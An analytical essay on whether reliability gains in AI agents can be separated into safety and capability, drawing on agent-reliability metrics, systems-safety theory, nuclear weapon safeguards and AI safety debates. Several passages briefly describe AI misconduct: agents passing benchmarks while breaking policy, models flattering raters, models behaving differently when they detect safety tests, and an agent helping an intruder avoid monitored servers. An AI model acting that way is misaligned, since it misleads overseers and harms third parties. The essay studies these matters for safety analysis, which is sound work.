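# Can reliability gains in AI systems be separated into safety and capability?

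## What reliability is, and what separating it would mean

Reliability is how dependably an AI system does what it is supposed to do. A reliable system gives the same result from one day to the next, copes with a reworded request or a broken connection, and keeps to its limits. Reliability matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as databases, browsers and command lines. A more reliable agent causes fewer accidents, but it may also be more useful to someone who means harm. The question is whether developers can reduce accidents without also helping that person. The answer affects what developers train for and what they might choose to slow down.

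Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and pays or declines. Someone else uses the same agent to attack a company's network, where it has to find a weak machine, get in, move on to other machines, and copy files. Which reliability improvements would help with the refunds but not the attack?

Recovering better from timed-out connections and issuing fewer malformed commands would help both the shop's desk and the intruder. Teaching the agent the shop's returns policy helps only the desk. Training it to refuse work on networks where its user has no authority hinders the intruder and does little for the desk. More accurate confidence estimates are harder to classify, because the shop would use them to pass doubtful cases to a person, while the intruder could use them to avoid an attempt likely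 to fail and set off an alarm.

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Researchers usually report it as an average success rate on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Task reliability is how dependably a system completes the task it was given, even if that task is harmful, such as breaking into a network. Constraint reliability is how dependably it stays within the limits set for it, for example by refusing certain requests or not exceeding its authority.

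A system can have high task reliability and still break its constraints. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents at simulated shop and airline service desks, with a second language model playing the customer. It scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the one correct end state and checking that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle, and the agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still pass if it issued the return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. Task success and obeying constraints are not always this separate. In one airline task, the correct outcome is to refuse a change to a basic economy ticket, so obeying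 the rule is most of the task.

### The four dimensions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the fullest current account of agent reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control handle reliability, and found four recurring concerns.

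Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when run repeatedly under identical conditions. It covers the outcome, the sequence of actions and the cost. For example, a refund agent is inconsistent if it approves the same request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two.

Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change, for example when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in a new order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1.

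Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence helps a user anticipate failure. Part of this is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. A code-reviewing agent is badly calibrated if it gives warnings with 90% confidence and only 55% of them are correct. The other part is discrimination, which is whether the agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer is well calibrated if 70% of them are right, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check.

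Safety in this scheme means only that harm is bounded when something goes wrong. A language model judge checks each run for broken constraints and grades them 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average because it can be high even when an agent commits severe violations. For example, an agent that commits a high-severity violation in one task out of a hundred scores 0.99.

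Consistency, robustness and predictability mostly describe task reliability, while the narrow safety score comes close to constraint reliability. None of the four depends on whether the work is worth doing. An intrusion agent could in principle score well on all of them, even on safety, because the intruder can write the list of constraints (for example, "never touch the monitored servers"). Constraint reliability protects third parties only when someone other than the person misusing the system sets the limits, and that person cannot remove them. The Princeton group similarly warns that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

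### Putting a number on consistency

To score outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each of T tasks several times, take p as the share of runs that succeed on a task, and average over the tasks:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

The formula is a rescaled variance. An outcome that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². If approval was the right answer, the refund request with three approvals in five has p = 0.6 and scores 0.2² = 0.04. A request that the agent always handles correctly (p = 1) scores 1, and so does one that it always gets wrong (p = 0), because the formula measures only consistency.

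The Princeton group used only five runs per task. If the runs are independent, an agent with a true success rate of 0.6 will have an average consistency score of about 0.23 over five runs instead of 0.04, because small samples often split four to one or five to nothing by luck.

Two other measures appear throughout this literature. The older is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) credits it to Chen (2021). It suits work like programming, where a test can identify an attempt that worked. For customer service, where every conversation matters, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. Both can be estimated from repeated runs. If three of five runs succeed, three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains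 two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. In general, for c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k) and that of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the two measures as p^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k when attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. Suppose two hypothetical agents each succeed 60% of the time on the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves six of them and always fails the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task.

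| | Average success | Outcome consistency | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 0.04 | 8% | 99% |

These agents would get the same score on a benchmark that reports only the average, as many papers do, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, too often from a single run. In *New Paper*, an essay on the Princeton research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature. The shop would prefer agent A because it can send the four hopeless kinds of case to a person, but an intruder who can try again might prefer agent B.

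Part of the argument about separation depends on which formula is used to measure reliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats average single-run success as capability and success on every run as reliability. The share of tasks that an agent solves on every run cannot exceed its average success rate, so under this definition a system cannot be highly reliable at a set of tasks without being highly capable at them. Under the Princeton formula it can, because agent A gets full marks for consistency even though it cannot solve four of the ten tasks.

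Even so, Rabanser and colleagues go a little far in calling their dimensions "independent of raw capability". This holds for outcome consistency in the middle of the accuracy range, where two agents with the same accuracy can have very different consistency scores, but not near the top. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 for 60% accuracy, 0.64 for 90% and 0.96 for 99%. In answering the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, they concede that a system that is always right is trivially consistent. They reply that the models they tested are far from always right on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones. They estimate in the essay that, for high-stakes autonomous work, reliability would stop being a separate issue only at an accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. That seems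 a fair defence of measuring reliability and capability separately for now, but a weaker argument that they will stay separate.

Repeated-run scores also depend on conventions that are easy to miss, such as assuming that runs are independent. Suppose the refund agent never errs, but the shop's order system is down two days in five. Five attempts on the same day then all succeed with probability 60%, while the formula for independent runs predicts 8%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats a large gap like this as a sign that the runs share a cause worth investigating. Another convention is the score a run needs to pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that gives each run a graded score, sets this threshold at 0.75. Raising it to 0.90 noticeably reorders the systems, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two pass^3 rankings, where 1 would mean no change.

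### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Engineers were arguing over what reliability and safety mean well before language models. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a founder of system safety, defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. She also separates requirements, which come from a system's mission, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of pursuing it. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and keeping toxins away from its neighbours is a constraint on how it does so. The plant can meet its production target every day while leaking toxins. Task reliability and constraint reliability apply the distinction between requirements and constraints to AI.

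Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applied Leveson's argument to AI in a response to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. He objects that the report treats safety as if it were the reliability of a model's outputs, and argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. It is not sufficient because an accurate facial recognition system does harm by working correctly when its users want to marginalise a group. It is not necessary because aviation can safely use AI weather predictions that are sometimes wrong, since real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Because safety depends on such arrangements around the model, people in this tradition describe it as a property of whole systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the same case against current approaches to AI safety, most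 of which work on the model or on technical parts added to it.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that employees, too, can compromise safety while doing their jobs very dependably in pursuit of production goals.

Reliability still matters to safety. Dobbe reports Leveson's view that reliability used to be a good proxy for safety, when most accidents came from parts that failed. A refund agent that pays out the wrong amount is a failing part in this sense, and making it more reliable will prevent losses. Dobbe's facial-recognition case stretches Leveson's definition of an accident, because somebody planned the loss. More reliability usually helps prevent accidents, though it is sometimes irrelevant to them, and it can make misuse worse.

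### Four senses of "separable"

Someone who asks whether safety gains and capability gains are separable could be asking about definitions, about statistics, about training or about access.

As defined here, reliability and capability are separable in most cases, meaning that a system could have more of one without having more of the other. Agents A and B are equally accurate but differ in consistency, and a program that refuses every request has perfect constraint reliability against intrusion but no capability. The exceptions, described above, are reliability measures that include capability and cases where accuracy is close to 100%.

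The statistical question is whether existing models with higher capability scores also tend to have higher reliability or safety scores. Two properties can be defined differently and still be correlated, as height and weight are. The Princeton finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy is evidence on this statistical question.

The causal question about training is whether some method improves one property and leaves the other roughly unchanged. Correlations across models can't show on their own whether such a method exists. Two properties might rise together only because developers work on both at once, and stop rising together once someone trains for only one. Two properties can also be weakly correlated across models even though no known method changes one without the other. For the two-job agent, the question is whether a developer can make it excellent at refunds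 without also making it better at intrusion.

Separation by access places no requirements on the model. A company could build one agent that is equally dependable at both jobs and let only the shop use it. This works as long as the company can tell the shop from the intruder and stop anyone from copying the model, regardless of the statistics or whether a selective training method exists.

Showing that reliability gains are separable in one of these senses therefore doesn't settle whether they are separable in the others. Separability by definition is the easiest to establish and the least useful, because it doesn't tell a developer what to do. Anyone who wants to hold back dangerous uses while reliability work continues needs a training method that affects the two jobs differently, or a way to control who gets the result.

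## The case that safety gains can be separated

Researchers who argue that safety can improve separately from capability concede that the two often rise together. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) accept that a more intelligent model could avoid failures more easily, but could also do more damage, by itself or in the hands of someone malicious. Their case for separation starts from the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind, so they want researchers to work on the moral virtues directly.

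### Capabilities externalities

A method that raises a model's score on some safety measure may raise only that score, or it may also make the model generally more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the added capability a capabilities externality, meaning a side effect of safety research. They argue that capability has a mixed effect on risk, so a better safety score that comes with more capability doesn't show that the model has become safer overall.

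They therefore propose judging safety research by how much it improves the balance between safety and general capability. They also call this balance a safety-capabilities ratio, but only loosely, because the two have no common unit. A researcher measures a method's effect on both safety and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or reward in Atari games. The method should improve safety more than ordinary progress in capability would have. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged.

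Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input or a behaviour is unusual. They plotted image models' accuracy on ImageNet against how well the models detected anomalies, and the more accurate models were generally better detectors. So a researcher could report a "safety gain" just by training a more accurate model. But some methods improve detection well beyond what a model's accuracy would predict, without substantially raising the accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to pursue gains of this second kind.

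Researchers can apply the same test to each part of a goal. Truthfulness, for example, consists of accuracy, calibration and honesty. An honest model asserts only what it believes to be true. Raising accuracy advances general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They are also wary of training models on users' preferences about summaries or code, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest modelling more lasting human values instead, such as knowledge and friendship.

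The test can miss reliability gains that would help someone who means harm. Agents A and B from the previous section both succeed 60% of the time, but only A always solves the same tasks. A method that turned B into A would leave average success unchanged, so a benchmark of average success would show no capabilities externality. Yet an intruder who expects only one attempt before an alarm goes off would gain a lot from knowing which tasks always work. Calibration, which counts as a safety goal under this scheme, has the same problem because it is useful to both the shop and the intruder. A small externality is good evidence that research won't speed up AI in general, which was Hendrycks and Mazeika's main worry, but weaker evidence that the research is useless to someone who means harm.

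Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer the objection that some safety problems can only be studied on more capable models, so safety researchers must build those models first. They reply that many neglected problems can already be studied, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities they need. This is reasonable advice for safety researchers, but it assumes that the rest of the field carries on as before. The AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*, a short textbook chapter, describes a broader aim, differential technological development, in which safety features are accelerated and more dangerous ones are slowed. Hendrycks and Mazeika's criterion helps much more with choosing what to accelerate than with choosing what to slow.

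### Separability as a definition

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, turns the criterion into a definition. It proposes defining AI safety, as a field of machine learning research, as a set of clearly delineated goals that are empirically separable from general advances in capability. "Safetywashing" means presenting a capability improvement as progress on safety.

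Ren and colleagues want measurements because they distrust the verbal arguments. People who defend alignment work, for example, distinguish what a system can do from its "aimability", or how readily someone can direct it towards a particular goal. Critics answer that people prefer smarter assistants, so aligning a model with their preferences amounts to making it smarter. Ren and colleagues find both arguments plausible but neither reliable, so they check, across dozens of models, whether scores on a safety benchmark rise with capability scores.

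The definition may well help a funder who wants to avoid paying for capability research under another name. It can't show that accidents and misuse can be separated in practice, because it counts only separable gains as safety gains. Suppose a developer makes the refund agent generally smarter and it stops paying out wrong amounts. The shop has fewer accidents, but the definition doesn't count the work that prevented them as safety research. Finding out how much accident prevention would remain without the contribution of general capability requires measurement.

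### Whose constraints?

Constraint reliability offers a more direct argument for separation. If a developer trains the agent to refuse more dependably when asked to break into a network, some of an intruder's requests that used to succeed will fail. The intruder gains nothing in return, because the agent has learned no new attacks and is no better at the old ones. The same goes for an agent that becomes better at staying within its authorised scope, for example by never opening the payroll database while handling refunds. Hendrycks and Mazeika list design principles of this kind from other industries, including least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task requires, and separation of duties, which prevents any agent from controlling or misusing the system alone.

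Small improvements of this kind can matter a great deal. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines": an event with success probability p has k nines, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose the event is that the agent refuses a request to attack a network. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds one nine and cuts the intruder's chance on each request by a factor of ten. If the intruder asks 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through falls from about 63% to about 10%. The formula works equally well for the event that an attack succeeds, and there each added nine helps the intruder. So before calling an extra nine a safety gain, one has to ask what the system has become more dependable at.

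One also has to ask who set the constraint. Here are three limits that the same agent might learn to respect:

| Limit | Who sets it | What happens if the agent obeys it more dependably |
|---|---|---|
| Do not work on networks where the user has no authority | The developer | The intruder loses a tool |
| Do not pay refunds above a fixed sum without approval | The shop | A dishonest customer finds it harder to cheat the shop |
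| Do not touch the monitored servers | The intruder | The attack is harder to detect |

Training the agent to respect the limits in its instructions will improve its behaviour in all three rows. An intruder also has good reason to want an obedient agent, since one that exceeds its orders might delete the files it was sent to copy. Ren and colleagues describe alignment as how well AI systems follow the goals of their operators, and they note elsewhere that people can have malicious preferences. An agent can therefore be well aligned in this sense and still be very useful to a criminal.

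The argument therefore has to be narrowed to limits that someone else sets and the user can't override. The developer's limits have to outrank the operator's, and the agent has to keep to that order when an operator pushes against it. Making the agent do this more reliably improves safety with no obvious benefit to the intruder. The phrase "keeps to its authorised scope" is too loose, because the scope could come from the owner of the network or from whoever is typing.

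Even the narrower claim has limits. A ranking with the developer at the top protects the public from users, but it doesn't protect anyone from a malicious developer or a government that takes control of one. The better the ranking works, the more reliably the AI would obey them. Some constraints also take skill to obey. To refuse work on networks where the user has no authority, the agent must be able to tell a break-in from a security test that the owner ordered. If it can't, it will turn away legitimate testers or help intruders. Part of the improvement may have to come from better understanding, which is a capability.

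### The always/never requirement

The best-developed precedent comes from nuclear weapons, which must always detonate when the president orders it and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these demands the always/never dilemma. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on how the United States keeps its nuclear weapons safe and under control, says that "safety is not synonymous with reliability". Reliability here is the probability that a weapon performs as its designers or the military intend, which is close to task reliability. Safety is the constraint that no nuclear detonation occurs unless the president directs it.

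The "always" and "never" requirements have separate targets. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash or a fire on a ship, before the enabling signals arrive, the limit is one in a million per accident. The "always" requirement lapses after a crash because nobody expects the weapon to remain fully reliable, but the weapon still has to meet the "never" requirement for safety.

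The military also tests the "always" side on its own. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of US Strategic Command's testing rules, planning figures include the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. Planners cannot infer from a high figure how likely a weapon is to detonate in a burning aircraft.

Engineers also built separate mechanisms for the "never" side. They enclose the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy, such as lightning. The gates in this barrier, called stronglinks, open only to a particular pattern of long and short pulses, and they lock if they receive any other. A modern weapon has two independent stronglinks. A person has to enter the pattern for one, which signals human intent, because the rules forbid storing that pattern in the weapon.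 The other usually gets its pattern from sensors that check whether the weapon is on its expected flight path.

A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the barrier itself. Engineers therefore add weaklinks, which are parts that the weapon needs to detonate and that fail at lower levels of heat or shock than the stronglinks. An accident severe enough to break the stronglinks will already have disabled the weapon. Sandia Lab News (2013), the newspaper of the laboratory that designed the first stronglinks in the 1960s, describes their purpose as improving safety without compromising reliability.

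Stronglinks protect against lightning and fire, but a person might guess the pattern. To guard against people, the United States uses permissive action links, locks that prevent a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a military safety manual, puts such devices under "use control", which covers measures that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use. A permissive action link restricts who can release the weapon's explosive power without changing that power, which is separation by access in the terms of the previous section.

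The precedent supports the idea that a system can reliably do something when authorised and reliably not do it otherwise, with different parts responsible for each. But the separation has drawbacks. Stronglinks and weaklinks both have to work properly when the president orders a detonation, so each is one more part that could fail. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to go off by accident, but some designs leave it out because it is heavier and takes up more room. The Department of Defense says that designers trade safety features against performance, and that not every type of warhead has all the safety features.

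### Limits of the comparison

Engineers can lock a warhead's one dangerous function, but a language-model agent has no single part that performs intrusions. Many steps of an attack, such as listing files or logging in to a machine, are also steps in ordinary work. A warhead's permissive action link only has to check a code, not interpret the order behind it. AI developers could similarly require credentials for certain kinds of work. Training a model to infer authority from a conversation is much less reliable, because an intruder can lie.

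Nuclear locks also raise the question of whose constraints they enforce. Wellerstein (2020) finds that in almost every nuclear-armed country, a single head of state appears to have the authority to order a nuclear attack. The locks protect against thieves, accidents and rogue officers, but not against a disastrous order from the person entitled to give it. The "always" half of the requirement is meant to ensure that such an order succeeds.

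People who operate a system may also resent its locks. A documentary by Sandia National Laboratories (2010) on the always/never problem covers the military's resistance to safety features, including permissive action links. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the launch checklist for Minuteman missiles had crews confirm that the code was eight zeroes. The Air Force later told Congress that a code of eight zeroes had never been used to enable a Minuteman. Both statements could be true, since nobody has launched a Minuteman in war. If Blair was right, the people the lock was meant to restrain had made it useless. An AI company under pressure to keep customers happy could make a model's limits useless in much the same way.

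The "always" and "never" halves are also harder to separate in a command system than in a warhead. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that states which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis increase the risk of unintended escalation. Such arrangements help guarantee that the weapons are ready, so they strengthen "always" but weaken "never". An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises any use. It argues that after a first limited strike, no command system can combine the flexibility that war requires with tight control over the remaining weapons. AI agents could face a similar conflict if operators want them to act quickly and without waiting for approval.

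Safety features can change how people use a weapon, too. A bomb that won't explode in a crash is easier to justify keeping on alert or stationing abroad, so militaries could deploy more bombs in more places, which would offset some of the safety gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a similar worry about AI, that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. In 2022 they thought that many companies still lacked credible safety efforts, but that the field should guard against this problem in future.

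Sharing with rivals is a practical test of separability. If a lock on nuclear weapons adds nothing to their usefulness, a country should be glad for its enemies to have it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when nuclear states have shared such technology. He argues that simple devices are easier to share because the basic idea is enough, while complex ones require engineers from both sides to work closely, which takes trust and can expose sensitive details of the weapons. A complex lock can therefore be hard to share because of what the helpers have to reveal, even if the lock itself would make nobody's weapons more destructive. An AI company helping a competitor make its model's refusals more dependable could face the same problem if the method only made sense alongside the rest of the helping company's training process.

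## The case that they cannot, and the two conclusions drawn from it

The opposing case starts from the faults that make AI systems unsafe to rely on. Current systems make confident mistakes, judge poorly where no answer key exists, and lose the thread of long tasks. These faults cause accidents, but they also limit what a system can do for anyone, including someone with harmful aims. The shop and the intruder from the earlier example would both run into them:

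| Fault | At the refund desk | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | The agent pays out on an order it has misread | The agent reports a way into the network that doesn't exist |
| Poor judgement without an answer key | It can't tell a genuine complaint from a fraud | It can't tell which machines are worth attacking |
| Losing the thread | It forgets that the customer has already had a credit | It forgets which machines it has already entered and sets off an alarm |

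Fixing one of these faults changes how the model works, and the shop and the intruder use the same model. Unless the fix somehow depends on the task, it will prevent accidents at the desk but also make the attack more likely to succeed.

People who make this argument often worry more about AI research than about intruders. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and a model that could do most of this work might improve its successors faster than anyone could check them. Safety researchers want AI help too, especially with alignment research. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution that used to be the field's main constraint, and that the field is now short of people who can turn a vague worry into a precise question and decide which questions matter. Africa doesn't expect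 AI to replace their judgement within 18 months. But research on making AI more powerful also needs good judgement about what to try next, so an AI that supplied it would probably speed up both fields.

The argument applies mainly to task reliability, because more dependable refusals don't help an intruder. Some gains in task reliability could even reduce capability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration a system needs to discover new strategies, and that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful.

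Their finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy shows that models can become more accurate without becoming much more consistent. This is not a stronger objection, because making models more consistent would still make them more capable.

### How narrow techniques spread

Perhaps a developer could fix a fault only where the fix helps safety. Some safety researchers would like AI to be better at philosophy, for example, because many questions about what people should want from AI cannot be tested by experiment. Sceptics doubt that anyone can make a model better at philosophy without making it better at messy reasoning in general.

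Their main example is the phrase "let's think step by step". Adding it to a request leads a model to write out intermediate reasoning, which often improves the answer. The phrase helped with all sorts of tasks, though someone might have recommended it purely for philosophical questions. It also encouraged work on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, although it had looked like a harmless way to get more out of an existing model. Training on logic problems has similarly improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks.

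This example combines a skill spreading within one model with a method spreading between developers. A model trained on philosophical arguments might get no better at planning AI experiments, but another company could read about the method and apply it to experiments. Testing the philosophy model would show only whether the skill had spread within that model. Keeping the method secret might stop other companies from copying it, though they can sometimes work it out from a vague description.

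The sceptics could change their minds if someone improved a narrow capability in a language model and found no more general mechanism behind the gain. That is the right kind of evidence to ask for, but it is hard to supply because nobody can prove that a method has no other use. Measuring how much of a gain spreads to other capabilities would be more practical. If a method greatly improved a model's philosophical reasoning and only slightly improved its ability to do AI research, safety researchers might still want it.

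### Learning from human feedback

The standard historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour even if they can't write down a formula for it.

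RLHF also made the models much more useful. A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a list. RLHF trains it to answer. This makes the model easier to direct, which helps safety, and also easier to sell.

What RLHF improves depends on what the raters reward. If they prefer that the model refuse requests for malicious software, it will learn to refuse. Rewarding code that runs will teach it to write working code, including malicious code if the refusals fail. Because raters can't check every claim, they sometimes reward answers that merely flatter them or sound confident. RLHF can therefore increase confident errors while making the model more obedient and polite.

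It is harder to establish how much RLHF sped up AI progress. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, so they might have developed something similar without safety researchers. Some of the speed-up may also have come from the investment that successful products attracted rather than from the technique itself. RLHF is good evidence that work with a safety motive can make AI generally more useful, but it doesn't show that all such work does so to the same degree.

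### Restraint

If the same work improves both safety and capability, safety researchers could conclude that they should not do it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, takes a strict position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Conjecture argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as plainly bad. It allows exceptions but requires much stronger evidence for them than people usually demand.

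Other safety researchers would accept a small speed-up in dangerous capabilities in return for a larger one in helpful capabilities. Whether this is a good trade depends on the numbers. Suppose a new method brings forward the date when AI can help substantially with safety research by s days, and the date when AI becomes dangerous by d days. Researchers lose s days of working without AI help and gain s − d days of working with it. If a day with help is worth m days without, the net gain in unaided days is

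m(s − d) − s

With s = 3 and d = 1, researchers swap three unaided days for two aided ones, which is worthwhile if m is above 1.5. With s = d = 1, they lose an unaided day and gain no aided ones, however good the help is. Advocates of restraint suspect that the real ratio of s to d is close to one to one, because the main obstacle to both helpful and dangerous AI is its inability to understand complicated subjects correctly. If they are right, safety researchers who want AI that makes fewer mistakes would do just as well to wait for it.

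Some safety work also can't go much faster with AI help. If m = 1, the net gain is −d, so any speed-up in dangerous capabilities is a loss. This could be true of campaigning for a pause in AI development or raising money for a new research programme. Better AI might even set the campaigners back, since AI companies have the most computing power and the best models, and could use them to lobby against a pause.

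The value of m also depends on whether researchers can trust the help. Current models can be dishonest or tell users what they want to hear, and a persuasive but mistaken safety plan could be worse than no plan. Advocates of restraint would therefore rather work on trustworthiness directly, for example by stopping models from behaving differently when they detect a safety test. They expect better reasoning to arrive anyway as companies build larger models and train them to do research. This argument seems to me the strongest part of their case, because it doesn't require the ratio to be exactly one to one. But work on trustworthiness has side effects too, since an agent that stops cheating on its tasks is easier to use for AI research of any kind.

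Advocates of restraint also see a dilemma for people who want to improve AI's judgement for safety's sake. These people tend to call the project tractable and say that AI companies have neglected it. When someone raises the side effects, they may reply that a small project can hardly speed up the field, because companies have invested billions in it and already found the easy improvements. These claims conflict if better judgement also helps capability research, because then the companies have missed an easy improvement. Denying that the skills overlap much would remove the conflict, but that overlap is the point in dispute. Someone could instead argue that companies neglect this kind of judgement because customers won't pay for it, but companies could still use it themselves once somebody else had worked out how to produce it.

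### Pressing on

Other safety researchers accept that more reliable AI will also be more powerful, and want it sooner. They assume that the leading companies will race ahead whatever safety researchers do. They fear "slop", meaning AI output that looks convincing but is wrong. A company might ask its AI for a safety plan, get a persuasive but flawed one, adopt it, and then build a much more powerful system that it can't control. A more reliable AI might have pointed out the flaw, or at least admitted that it didn't know. On this view, publishing a method that makes AI reason more honestly could be worthwhile even if it speeds up progress everywhere, because everyone would make fewer mistakes.

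Critics object that an AI that produces slop is a weak AI. If its safety plans don't work, its plans for building a more powerful AI shouldn't work either. The reply is that the two kinds of plan get different feedback. A company can quickly test whether proposed changes make its model score higher, and discard those that fail. It may take years to discover that a safety plan was wrong, and by then it may be too late. So an AI with poor judgement could still contribute a lot to capability research, because testing would filter out most of its bad ideas.

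I find this reply convincing, but it also weakens the shared premise. If capability research can get by with poor judgement and quick tests, while safety research can't, then better judgement should help safety research more, and s would be larger than d in the formula. The difference may not be large, because ordinary science also needs people to notice when an experiment isn't measuring what they think it is. A company that wants AI to do science will want this kind of judgement too.

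A further difficulty is that AI with better judgement will presumably arrive anyway at some point on the way to superhuman AI, and the world will get its harms and benefits then. Developing it sooner helps only if that lengthens the period between AI with good judgement and dangerous AI. This could happen if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, would still be holding back dangerous AI. It would also matter whether companies listened to the better AI's warnings, since a company determined to carry on regardless would ignore them and use the AI to move faster.

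Greenblatt and Stastny offer a more selective version of pressing on in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. They use "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. They expect this to become harder to avoid as AI becomes more capable, partly because companies that refuse to defer will fall behind. They think it is safest to defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than they need to be.

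Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AI to be able to take over safety work sooner, relative to when it reaches more dangerous milestones. To take over that work, the AIs would have to be broadly aligned and good at both AI research and messy conceptual questions. Greenblatt and Stastny would prefer not to bring the dangerous milestones forward as well, but they accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

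The proposal's appeal is clearest when time is short. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a reckless rival, and the safety work it needs would take people 25 years. Only AIs could plausibly do the work 100 times faster, as finishing within the lead would require. But handing it over to AIs that are good at philosophy and secretly untrustworthy could be disastrous, so the proposal depends on solving much of the alignment problem first. A comment on *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* praises it for asking which useful skills the market isn't already supplying. Those skills are the best ones to work on, since companies will develop the rest anyway.

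### Reliability for its own sake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want reliable agents because people are already using unreliable ones, not as part of a plan to hand safety research to AIs. In the Princeton study of agent reliability, they, Rabanser and other colleagues recommend designing agents for reliability as well as capability. To the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, they reply partly that evaluating reliability is "a basis for accelerating model development", because developers must understand why agents fail before they can build more capable ones.

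That is close to the shared-bottleneck argument, except that the Princeton group count the acceleration as a benefit. They say they are confident of this, but their experiments don't test it. In their impact statement, they warn that developers could game reliability scores or use them to justify deploying an agent too early, but they don't mention that an attacker might also want a reliable agent.

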